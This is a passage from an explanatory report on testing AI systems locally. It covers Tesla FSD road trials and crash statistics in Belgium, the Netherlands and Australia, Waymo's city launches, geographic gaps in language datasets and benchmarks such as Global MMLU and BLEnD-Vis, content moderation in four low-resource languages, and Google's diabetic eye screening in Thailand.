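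Other countries have depended heavily on the Dutch review, so any weakness in it would matter well beyond the Netherlands.

### What changed before the vote

France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population, so without them Tesla would need almost every other country's support to reach 65%. Both had doubts about FSD but now support it, after Tesla made changes. Drivers could previously set FSD to go up to 50% above the speed limit. Tesla cut this to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and warnings to pay attention come earlier.

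Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, reports that the German transport ministry accepted the 10% margin because small excesses can sometimes help traffic flow. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French transport minister said on 4 December that France would vote in favour. Jakobi reports that all parties still thought further technical changes were needed before an EU-wide release.

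These changes address objections that regulators could judge without crash data, such as those about speeding and inattentive drivers, but FSD's crash rate on European roads remains as uncertain as before. The French ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring once French customers have the system, which would add data from a country where Tesla lists fewer than 90,000 test miles.

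## Local road tests in Belgium, Australia and Waymo's new cities

Tesla's European test mileage was too small to show how often cars using FSD crash. Finding the rules and road features that the system handles badly is easier. A fault that occurs on half of all visits to a kind of street has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five visits, while a fault that occurs on 1% of visits would take about 300 visits to have a 95% chance of appearing. A local road test lasting a few days can therefore reveal a country's most common problems, if testers seek out unusual roads.

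### The Flemish trial

On 13 May 2026, Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, authorised Tesla to test FSD on its roads with one car (Insurance Journal, 2026). The region's mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, did not want to repeat the Dutch review. She said Flanders had access to all of the Dutch regulator's test data, so a short trial was enough to assess the differences between the two countries' roads and rules (*Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

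According to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests*, the trial concentrated on these features:

- trams
- cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists
- advisory cycle lanes painted on the road
- the signs that mark the start of a built-up area
- supplementary signs, the small plates that change what a larger sign means
- temporary signals at roadworks

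Choosing the features in advance is a sensible form of stratified sampling, because 5,000 km of ordinary driving might include few of them. Tesla finished the driving by 5 June, about three weeks after the authorisation. Flanders did not yet have the complete Dutch approval file.

De Ridder's officials sent their advice on 10 June, and by 12 June the minister had accepted the Dutch approval for the whole of Belgium. Neither the advice nor a test report seems to be public, so the best account of the results is De Ridder's letter, machine-translated in Tesla Oracle's *Belgium approves Tesla FSD*. De Ridder wrote that the tests showed a "predominantly defensive, cautious, and anticipatory" driving style that took account of pedestrians and cyclists. The officials also raised concerns about how well FSD fitted Belgian traffic and how drivers interacted with it. De Ridder asked them to keep discussing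 these concerns with Tesla and the Dutch regulator, along with a phased rollout and user information in Belgium's languages.

The letter has no figures, so it does not show how many cycle streets or tram crossings the car met, or how often the driver intervened at them. The public therefore cannot tell whether Flanders had weak evidence, such as three correct passes along a cycle street, or strong evidence, such as 300.

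OECD's *Tesla FSD Approved in Flanders Despite Safety Warnings and Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, is more critical, describing internal safety warnings, repeated traffic violations and an accident caused by the system. The cause of the accident is disputed. Basenor's *Belgium's FSD Accident Wasn't FSD's Fault* gives De Ridder's version, in which the driver took the wheel at a roundabout to turn off earlier than FSD intended and hit a stationary vehicle. De Ridder signed the approval and so had a reason to defend it, but the account is specific. Tesla's statistics might still count such a crash against FSD under their five-second rule.

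### The Johanna test around Brussels

From 20 to 22 July, Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Tesla Model 3 with FSD for about 400 km, choosing mostly streets with low speed limits. A camera filmed the car's screen and the road ahead. The software was version 14.2.2.6, the latest in Europe when De Ridder signed the approval.

Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that Johanna used FSD's Standard mode, set the permitted margin over the speed limit to zero and turned off an option that adjusts the maximum speed to the surroundings. The car should therefore have kept as close to the limit as its settings allowed.

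The table combines figures from Carscoops and Vlk's *Tesly s FSD ignorují třicítky a dál jezdí 50*. Home zones are residential streets with a 20 km/h limit.

| Type of street | Limit (km/h) | Tested | FSD exceeded the limit | Speed where it did (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones | 30 | 29 | 16 | 44 |
| Home zones | 20 | 12 | 5 | 26 |
| Cycle streets | 30 | 6 | 2 | 38 and 42 |

The 44 km/h figure is the average of the highest speeds the car reached on the 16 segments, as Carscoops explains, although johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) and several news reports call it the average speed. The johanna.be summary also cites the World Health Organization as saying that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30. That comparison applies only if the car hits someone at its top speed without braking first.

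On about 90% of the segments in 30 km/h zones, the car also displayed the wrong limit, usually 50 km/h. Johanna compared this to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver" that the limit was higher than it was. Tesla's speed assistant normally warns drivers who go too fast, but Vlk reports that it gave no warning while FSD was on.

FSD did worst on the six cycle streets. It never displayed the right speed limit, and on one street it showed 70 km/h. It tried to overtake a cyclist five times on one street and twice on another. According to Vlk, the driver had to stop every attempt. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Johanna's conclusion that FSD "neither recognizes nor appropriately responds to" the rules for these streets. Landymore's title goes well beyond the evidence, because Johanna also found that FSD was generally cautious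 and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way before it had to.

The sample is small. Based on 16 of 29 segments, the 95% interval for the share on which FSD would speed is about 38% to 72%, assuming Johanna's segments were typical of 30 km/h zones in Brussels. The group tested one car with one software version over three days. The cycle street result is still informative, because FSD got the limit right on none of the six streets. If it normally got half of them right, that would happen less than 2% of the time.

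A fault this common would almost certainly have appeared in 5,000 km of driving planned partly around cycle streets. The Flemish officials' concern about Belgian traffic probably included it, although De Ridder's letter doesn't mention cycle streets. If so, the Flemish trial revealed the problem and the minister decided that driver supervision was an adequate safeguard until Tesla fixed it.

Johanna sent its report to the Dutch regulator, RDW, and the Flemish ministry on 7 September, asked both to reconsider their approvals, and published it on 24 September. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports their replies. RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish ministry, called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said the driver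 "remains 100% responsible". Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

Vasquez notes in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* that RDW has to approve every software update in advance. A fix for cycle streets would therefore reach Belgian cars only after Tesla had made it and RDW had approved it, although Lesenne's description could give the impression that the cars will correct themselves as they drive around Brussels. The driver's responsibility is also harder to exercise when the screen shows the wrong speed limit.

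### Misread signs and deliberate speeding

FSD can break a speed limit because it has the limit wrong, or because Tesla designed it to exceed the limit to keep up with traffic, even when it has the limit right. Speeding to keep up with traffic is one of the exemptions Tesla asked European regulators for. The Brussels results mostly point to FSD having the limit wrong.

Vlk gives more detail for 21 of the segments in 30 km/h zones. The car missed the 30 km/h sign on six of them. It recognised the sign on the other 15 but changed the limit shown to the driver on only three. Better sign recognition alone would therefore not have fixed 12 of the 18 errors.

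Johanna also drove an ordinary Citroën C3 along the same segments, and it recognised every sign correctly, so the signs were not too worn, hidden or unusual for a camera to read. It is unclear why the Tesla went back to 50 km/h. Since 50 is the standard limit in towns, the software may fall back on it when it cannot determine how far a sign applies. A zone sign stands at the entrance and covers every street inside, so a car that treats it as the limit for one street would drop it at the next turn. Johanna's results fit this explanation but do not test it.

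Where the car showed a 50 km/h limit and peaked at around 44 km/h, it stayed within the limit it had adopted. johanna.be also reports that speeds were higher in free-flowing traffic. This makes it less likely that the car was speeding only to keep up with others, though Johanna did not record how fast the surrounding traffic was moving.

This weakens Tesla's main defence on speeding, which compares FSD with the surrounding traffic when FSD was exceeding the limit it had detected. If "detected" means the limit the car adopted, the sample would exclude a Tesla driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone while displaying a limit of 50.

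The smaller speed margin that helped win German and French support has the same weakness. It limits deliberate speeding but doesn't help when the car adds the margin to the wrong speed limit. Johanna had already set the car's margin to zero.

### A hundred days in Queensland

FSD is already available to customers in Australia, where people drive on the left. *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes a longer test by researchers at the University of Queensland. They used a Tesla Model Y with FSD on Queensland roads every day for more than 100 days and recorded over 500 events they considered safety-critical. They have started a public archive of such events, called White Box Autonomy.

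The 500 events include both driver interventions and cases that showed an important limitation in how FSD interpreted the road, so not all of them were near misses. Zheng gives no total distance, so the events can't be converted to a rate per kilometre or compared with Tesla's figures. The researchers intervened on every trip, but how surprising that is depends on trip length and how readily the drivers took over. Tesla's own safety drivers intervened about once every 10 km on deliberately difficult routes in European cities.

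Zheng, a professor of civil engineering, thought the car was more capable than many people realise and often drove with a precision people would struggle to match. Its mistakes stood out because an experienced driver would not have made them. The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge near Zheng's home. At a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard after the car in front stopped, because FSD might otherwise have stopped on the tracks.

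Some of the faults involve Australian rules or road design:

- **School zones:** These have a lower limit at certain times of day. The researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at limits like these. Once FSD did slow down for a school zone, but it was evening and the limit no longer applied.
- **Zipper merges:** Where two lanes become one, Australian drivers take turns according to who is ahead. In one case neither FSD nor the other car slowed down, and Zheng had to intervene.
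- **Roundabouts:** FSD often struggled with complex ones, which are common in Australia.

These situations also arise in the United States, where schools have lower speed limits at certain times and drivers have to merge, but the signs and customs differ. Other faults on Zheng's list could happen almost anywhere. FSD mistook people on e-scooters for pedestrians, misread steep or poorly marked streets full of parked cars, and became less accurate when bad weather hid the lane markings. Zheng's article does not mention kangaroos, the local hazard that had troubled Volvo.

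The trial had no American comparison, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from moving FSD to Australia. Driving for the same number of days in a city like Phoenix, with the same rules for intervening, would help separate local faults from general ones. Zheng's main conclusion does not depend on this comparison. Most of the events were everyday situations, so a short test on ordinary local roads would have found them.

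Zheng, whose post the state's transport department sponsors, wants road authorities to paint clearer lane markings and repeat speed signs more often. Repeated signs might have helped in Brussels, where the Tesla detected a sign but then stopped applying its limit. But the Citroën handled the existing signs, which suggests that fixing Tesla's software would cost less there than adding signs.

### Dutch crashes after approval

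Road tests find faults, but only crash data can show how often drivers fail to catch them. On 9 June, Tesla published its first figures for Dutch customers, covering 10 April to 5 June. The last column below, calculated from the counts Vasquez lists, shows how many collisions the FSD cars would have had at the manual-driving rate for the same kind of road.

| Road | FSD km (millions) | FSD collisions | Manual km (millions) | Manual collisions | FSD collisions expected at manual rate |
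|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 16.6 | 0 | 158.7 | 33 | 3.5 |
| Other roads | 7.0 | 3 | 152.9 | 109 | 5.0 |
| All | 23.6 | 3 | 311.6 | 142 | 8.4 |

Tesla's headline figure was 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving. Like Tesla's North American total, this overstates FSD's advantage, because about 70% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 51% of the manual distance. With the same mix of roads, the ratio is about 2.8.

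Off the highways, where Belgian and Australian testers found most of their problems, the difference could easily be chance. The incidence rate ratio, which is FSD's collision rate divided by the manual rate, is 0.60, so FSD had 40% fewer collisions per kilometre. But at the manual rate one would expect 4.99 collisions in that distance, and the chance of three or fewer is

e^(−4.99) × (1 + 4.99 + 4.99²/2 + 4.99³/6) ≈ 0.27

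If FSD made no difference, a result this good or better would happen about 27% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.12 to 1.8, so the data fit anything from a large reduction in collisions to a large increase. Reliably detecting a true 40% reduction would take roughly 60 million km of non-highway driving. At the pace of those first eight weeks, Dutch drivers would need about 16 months to cover that distance.

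The highway result is stronger. At the manual collision rate, there would be only about a 3% chance of no collisions in 16.6 million km. As with the North American figures, drivers' choices about when to turn FSD on might still explain the result. The people who bought the system in its first two months may also have been unusually attentive.

Tesla also reported 14.9 times fewer emergency braking events with FSD. Tesla did not break that figure down by type of road, so it doesn't show whether customers' cars had the same trouble on local roads as Tesla's European test cars.

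A week after Tesla published its figures, RDW wrote that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Tesla had counted three collisions over almost the same distance, 23.6 million km. Both statements can be true if RDW considers an incident relevant only when the system caused it, or only when it was serious. RDW did not define the term, and Tesla gave no details of the three collisions. Tesla's count includes crashes that other drivers caused, so FSD was not necessarily at fault in all three. Anyone who read only RDW's statement could easily think there had been no collisions.

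It is also unclear how RDW will handle faults in other countries. ETSC reports that a Swiss representative asked at a meeting on 1 July whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval. RDW answered that if a situation arose in such a country, it would contact the authorities there. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine crashes involving these systems and publish their findings, as they do in aviation, because every car with the same software may have the same fault.

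### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opens its robotaxi service one city at a time. Its taxis carry passengers without a driver who could correct a misread sign, so the company does much of its local work before opening. In Munich, it planned to begin by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It has taken a similar approach in Tokyo and London. Moon (2026) reports in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan* that the two companies will test self-driving Toyota bZ4X cars in Japan in 2027.

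The maps matter most for faults like those in Brussels. According to an older Waymo page, its maps record the bike lanes in each area it serves, and its cars check the map against what their sensors detect. A map can also record a cycle street or a 30 km/h zone, so the car need not work out the rule from a single sign at the entrance. But somebody has to keep the map up to date, and the car can carry passengers only where Waymo has done the mapping. Tesla's customers can use FSD on any suitable road in a country that has approved it, including roads nobody at Tesla has tested.

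Waymo also publishes its crash record for each city where it already operates, with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Readers can see whether a good average hides a poor record in one city. The data cannot give a crash rate for Munich or London until the service has covered many miles there.

Waymo opened to the public in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, but its advance testing had missed a fault in how its cars responded to stopped school buses. Later that year the city's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. The rule was not new to the company, since every US state requires drivers to stop for school buses and Waymo had already carried passengers in Phoenix for years. School buses are on the road for only a few hours a day, just as Queensland's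 school-zone limits apply only at certain times, and this may have made the fault hard to find in ordinary test driving.

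## Languages and local knowledge in AI benchmarks

Language models get much less local testing than driving systems, which have to be driven in a new country to be tested there. Most countries have few language datasets of their own, and developers often test a model in another language by translating an English test instead of writing a new one.

### Which countries have language datasets

Text is harder to trace to a country than a photo of a street, because a sentence in Spanish could come from any of about twenty countries. In their atlas of language datasets, Nwatu and colleagues therefore never assigned a dataset to a country just because it was in a widely spoken language.

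The researchers started with almost 120,000 records of research papers from 1952 to 2025. A classifier picked out the papers that seemed to present a dataset, and a language model extracted the details from the full text. People who checked 400 of the results found that some papers had only reused an existing dataset. They also found that the model had inferred some datasets' countries from the authors' employers or a passing mention. For example, it had classed one dataset as American because its creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers.

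The researchers then processed the papers again under stricter rules and sorted the datasets into three groups:

- **Explicit:** the paper directly connects the data to a country, for example by naming the place where people collected it.
- **Inferred:** there is an indirect but specific clue, such as Egyptian Arabic for Egypt.
- **Unattributed:** the evidence is too weak. A label such as English, French, Arabic or Swahili is not enough.

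Of the 13,462 datasets, 2,447 had explicit evidence. The United States had 631 of them, China 368 and India 233, while 121 of the 197 countries had ten or fewer. Datasets that cover several countries count once for each.

The strict rules leave many datasets without a country. Human curators found explicit evidence of a country for 181 of the same datasets, but the automated method assigned one to only 87 of them. When it did assign a country, it was nearly always right. The curators also searched beyond the archive of papers and found datasets for 192 of the 197 countries, so at least 34 of the 39 countries with no records in the archive have a dataset.

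As with the image captions, some of the datasets with no attributed location are probably American. About 71% of the unattributed datasets include English, compared with 50% of those with explicit evidence of location.

Language labels also make datasets seem to cover more countries than they do. Among French datasets with a known country, France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63%, and all other countries, including the French-speaking ones in Africa, share the rest. A good score in French may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would serve users in Senegal.

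Dataset production is more geographically concentrated than dataset coverage. The researchers paired each dataset's producing countries with the countries it represents. Ten producing countries accounted for 61% of these pairs. The United States alone accounted for 21%, and only about a quarter of its pairs were for datasets about the United States itself. American institutions helped produce 60% of the datasets about the United States, whereas Nigerian institutions helped produce 22% of those about Nigeria and Russian institutions 14% of those about Russia.

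### Missing tasks

Nwatu and colleagues also sorted the datasets into 30 kinds of task, such as translation, summarisation and speech recognition. Across 197 countries, that makes 5,910 combinations of country and task, and 79% of them have no dataset with explicit evidence. Counting the inferred countries lowers this only to 75%.

Low dataset totals alone account for about half of the empty country-task combinations. Each dataset counts towards one task, so a country with ten datasets can cover at most ten tasks. The 121 countries with ten or fewer datasets therefore leave at least 2,420 combinations empty.

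Countries with more datasets have gaps too. Among the 77 countries with at least ten datasets, the typical country covered 11 of the 30 tasks, and its three most common tasks made up more than half of its datasets. The United States and China each covered 27 tasks, India 22, Egypt 15 and Belgium 7.

The researchers describe a typical gap in which a country has datasets for translation or for judging whether a text is positive or negative, but few or none for question answering, reasoning or safety. Developers then have to rely on tests from elsewhere, and safety testing done mainly in English can miss weaknesses in other languages.

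### Translating a test does not make it local

MMLU is a widely used English-language test of general knowledge, with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers often machine-translate it to test models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of MMLU depends on knowledge of particular places.

For Global MMLU, 200 annotators reviewed 50 questions from each subject in the MMLU benchmark, 2,850 in all. At least three people judged whether answering each question required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English. A question counted as "culturally sensitive" if at least half of its annotators gave it the same mark. This applied to 792 questions, or 28%.

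Among the questions tied to a region, 84.9% needed knowledge of North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). Those questions made up roughly one in six of all the questions the annotators reviewed. Among the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% about South Asian culture and 1.1% about African culture.

The 28% figure depends on a broad definition of cultural knowledge, which included philosophical concepts and logical fallacies even though students in many countries learn about them. Other questions are plainly local, including a whole subject on moral scenarios that requires judgements by the moral standards of the United States. The share of questions classed as culturally sensitive was 68% in the humanities and only about 3% in science and mathematics.

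One of the accounting questions is about the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules on sales that American states have adopted. It asks when a seller implicitly guarantees that goods suit the buyer's particular purpose. In shortened form, the options are:

- **A:** The buyer has a particular purpose and relies on the seller's judgement.
- **B:** The buyer has a particular purpose and the seller regularly deals in such goods.
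- **C:** The seller knows the purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement.
- **D:** The seller knows the purpose and regularly deals in such goods.

The answer is C. The seller has to know the purpose, which rules out A and B, and the buyer has to be relying on the seller, which rules out D.

A Swahili translation of the question would have the same answer, because it would still be about American law. A Kenyan accountant could understand every word and still not know which option is right. A model that chose C would show that it can read Swahili and knows some American law, but not whether it knows Kenyan law.

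Other questions remain valid after translation. In one, a factory stops a machine when a sample of ball bearings seems to be the wrong size, and the test-taker must say what would happen if the check missed a real fault. The correct answer, that the machine would keep making bearings of the wrong size, is the same in Nairobi as in New York.

A model's score on a translated test can therefore rise without the model gaining any local knowledge. If a model improves by ten points on the culturally sensitive 28% of questions, its overall Swahili score rises by 2.8 points, even if everything it learned was about the United States and Europe.

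### How the rankings and scores change

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the ranking on all questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed places on the culturally sensitive questions, by an average total of 7.3 positions. On the rest, 3.4 models changed places, by a total of 3.7 positions. Most of these moves were by one position, but some small models moved by up to five.

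Much of this difference would appear even if culture had no effect. The other questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. A score on 792 questions also has a margin of error of about three points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores. The results show that the choice of questions affects the ranking, but they are weak evidence that American content is the reason.

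The models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions. The larger open models averaged 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the rest. Most of the culturally sensitive questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models did well, while the rest include most of the science and medicine questions. On a smaller test with 200 questions of each kind and a more even mix of subjects, models did worse on the culturally sensitive questions.

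Translation is another source of error. Human reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine translations they checked. On culturally sensitive questions in Yoruba, a West African language, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with machine translations than with human ones. In French, models generally did better with human translations. The researchers suspect that the models learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test overstates how well a model understands Yoruba as people write it.

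### Asking about local life in English

A translated MMLU tests mostly Western knowledge in the local language. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, did the reverse and asked in English about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. They took the facts from an earlier dataset, for which people had answered questions about food, sport, family and work where they live. The researchers turned each fact into three kinds of multiple-choice question:

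- **Region given:** "What is a common snack for preschool kids in West Java?" The options are toast, candy, mashed potato rice and jelly, and the answer is jelly.
- **Region asked:** The question asks where jelly is a common snack for preschool children. The options are Greece, North Korea, Assam and West Java.
- **Region asked, with a picture:** The question and options are the same, but a picture of the snack replaces its name.

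The test has 21,782 questions of each kind. Below are the average scores of 12 vision-language models, as percentages. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Place | Region given | Region asked | Region asked, with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
| Assam (India) | 46.6 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
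| Average of all 16 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 69.6 |

Asking models for the region lowered the average by only two points but widened the gap between the United States and North Korea from 15 points to 42. Tan and colleagues suggest that when models are uncertain, they choose a place that appears often in their training data. Such a guess is often right for the United States and almost never for North Korea.

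Suppose a model knows 40% of the facts about the United States and 40% of those about North Korea, and guesses the rest. When the question names the region and asks for a snack or sport, the model picks at random and gets a quarter of its guesses right, so it scores 55% for both countries. When the question asks for the region, suppose the model always guesses the best-known place on the list. If the United States is the best-known place and North Korea the least-known, all its guesses are right for the United States and wrong for North Korea, so it scores 100% and 40%. The gap grows from zero to 60 points although the model knows the same share of facts about both countries.

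The wording may also make some questions unfair. Children eat jelly in Greece as well as in West Java, for example. The researchers removed questions where another listed region was also a valid answer, but their check could miss answers that nobody gave for that other region. Places with less distinctive answers will then get lower scores when the question asks for the region.

The researchers found another possible sign of bias in the models' wrong answers, but the comparison does not support that explanation. The models gave the same wrong answer with and without the picture on 8.1% of the questions about North Korea, compared with 2.0% of those about the United States. However, they got far more questions about North Korea wrong. Among the questions they got wrong both with and without the picture, the wrong answer was the same about a quarter of the time for both countries.

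Scores were higher with pictures partly because the surroundings in a picture can reveal the region. The researchers had named the region when they asked an image generator for each snack or sport. To check that generated pictures were a fair substitute for photographs, they tested three models on 100 facts with both. Average accuracy was 74.7% with generated pictures and 76.3% with photographs. The small difference is reassuring overall, but 100 facts is only about six per region, too few to show whether the pictures of Algeria are as good as those of the United States.

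### Tests written in each country

Translating a test gives every language the same questions, so scores are easy to compare, but the questions still reflect the country where they were written. Tests built from local exams avoid this problem. Singh and colleagues list several, including tests for Arabic, Indonesian, Thai and Korean, and INCLUDE, which draws on local exams in 44 languages.

Scores on local exams, such as the civil-service exams from Taiwan and Japan, are harder to compare because the exams vary in difficulty. Comparing a model's score with the scores of people who sat the same exam would help show whether a low score reflects harder questions or weaker local knowledge.

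*Global MMLU* and *BLEnD-Vis* tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much stronger, so the scores above are a poor guide to current ability, and the gaps in percentage points have probably narrowed. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models in *BLEnD-Vis*, already scored 92% on the questions with pictures, which leaves little room for those questions to show gaps in stronger models.

A separate question is whether errors in Yoruba, or about life in Assam, have fallen as fast as errors in English or about the United States. The same question arose for poor and rich homes on Dollar Street. Answering it would require testing the same current models on questions that local people wrote and on English questions of similar difficulty.

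### Content moderation in four languages

Social media companies use automated filters and human moderators to find posts that break their rules. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied how this works in four languages with little training data. They work with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit organisation in Washington. The report combines separate studies of each language, beginning with Elswah's (2024) *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, which covers the Arabic dialects of north-west Africa.

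Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and held discussions with language technology specialists. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users online between April 2024 and March 2025. The respondent counts for each language below are calculated from the published percentages. Kiswahili is another name for Swahili.

| Language | Countries | Respondents | Had a post removed or restricted | Worried about removals |
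|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 41% | 62% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 22% | 50% |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 58% | 78% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 42% | 69% |

These figures are not error rates, because some of the removed posts probably did break the rules. Kiswahili speakers whose posts were removed gave rule-breaking as one of the main reasons, while about two thirds of Tamil speakers with removed posts thought the company wanted to silence their opinions. The survey also had no English-speaking group, so it can't show whether moderation is worse in these languages than in English.

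The interviews give better evidence of what goes wrong. A representative of one company said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Some moderators had to judge Tamil posts from English machine translations, and nobody told them the original language.

Elswah and colleagues also found that companies test their automated tools on machine-translated benchmarks, which have the same problem as a translated MMLU. Tamil speakers reported caste-based abuse and slurs, which an English test may not include. If it doesn't, its Tamil translation won't either, and a filter could miss every caste slur without lowering its score.

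The text used to train filters also differs from what people post. Much of the Tamil training text comes from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature, while many users write Tamil in Latin letters or mix it with English. Young Kiswahili speakers use Sheng, a fast-changing variety of the language. People spell the same Quechua word in different ways, even within one dialect.

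Users said the company missed harmful posts and wrongly removed others. It left up harassing messages that one interviewee had repeatedly reported, but removed the interviewee's own screenshots of them. Former Quechua moderators said they had left harmful posts online because the insults had no Spanish equivalent in the rules. Some people deliberately used Quechua to post things they expected the company to remove in Spanish.

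### Errors that more data would not fix

Some of the failures come from the moderation rules. Companies based in the United States mostly apply one set of rules worldwide, and users said that some of these rules did not list caste-based abuse as a form of harassment. A filter that applied such rules perfectly would still leave that abuse online.

TikTok adapts some of its rules to each country. It allowed Kenyan users to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such posts from Tanzania. A Kiswahili test with one correct answer for each video would therefore be wrong for one of the two countries. Local rules can also suppress speech that challenges local norms, for example on women's rights or LGBTQ+ issues.

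Staffing also causes errors because companies often assume that anyone who speaks a language can moderate all its varieties. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most of the Tanzanian content. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave about 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Their decisions also become training data for automated filters, so when a moderator misunderstands an unfamiliar dialect, a model can learn from the wrong label.

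*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) also looks beyond data shortages. It draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful posts in the same four languages.

Users have changed how they write to get past the filters. Arabic speakers replaced letters with numbers, left out the dots that distinguish letters, or used a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. Tamil speakers added asterisks or spaces inside words. Training data rarely includes these variations, so each change makes the filters less accurate. Poor moderation therefore causes a distribution shift that is hard to fix with a static test set.

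About 61% of the Maghrebi Arabic speakers said they did not trust social media platforms with their content, while more than half of the Quechua speakers said they did. Much of the distrust in the Maghreb concerned the removal of posts about the war in Gaza, which users often attributed to politics.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, puts moderators in charge of content from their own country and relies less on automated tools. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied, but it has only about three million users, and the researchers doubted that the method would work for a much larger company.

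Researchers who speak these languages have collected posts in particular dialects, labelled them with the help of students and friends, and published the results. Few companies seem to have adopted this work, though larger ones could make more use of it.

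## Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes causes small blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to leak or become blocked. The damage shows up in a photograph taken through the pupil, often before the patient notices any change in sight. Doctors can treat the disease if they find it early, but it can otherwise cause permanent blindness (Peng and Gulshan, 2016, *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*). Many places where diabetes is common have too few specialists to check everyone's photographs, so Peng, Gulshan and others at Google trained a system to do it.

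Google later tested the system on pictures of Thai patients, before nurses used it in Thai clinics. Thailand was therefore in the test data, unlike most of the places where the image services and driving systems did badly, but the system still had problems in the clinics.

### Accuracy on test pictures in 2016

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained the system on 128,175 retinal photographs from an American screening network and three Indian eye hospitals. American eye doctors and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The researchers then tested the system on 9,963 other photographs from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals.

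The system had to detect "referable" disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling at the centre of the retina. At that point, guidelines recommend closer follow-up instead of a yearly check. Two measures describe how well it did:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of pictures with the disease that the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of pictures without the disease that it correctly leaves alone.

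The system gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a cut-off that its developers choose. A lower cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms. With the cut-off meant for screening, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity was 93.4% on the American pictures, and they were 96.1% and 93.9% on the French ones.

About 8% of the American pictures showed referable disease. In a typical 1,000 of these pictures, the system would flag about 76 of the 78 with the disease and about 61 of the 922 without it. These figures cover only pictures that the doctors considered clear enough to grade fully.

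### The test on Thai patients

Thailand has about 1,500 eye doctors, including 200 retina specialists, for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of these doctors work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. The health ministry's national eye-screening programme, which began in 2013, aims to check at least 60% of patients but had reached fewer than half each year, partly because it lacked trained people to grade the eye photographs.

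These figures come from *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), which tested a newer version of Google's system on the programme's pictures. The study drew 7,517 patients at random from the national diabetes registry, in proportion to the number of patients in each of the country's 13 health regions. The pictures dated from 2015 and 2017 and came from several makes of camera. The study compared the system with 13 of the programme's graders, one from each region, some of whom were eye doctors and others nurses or technicians.

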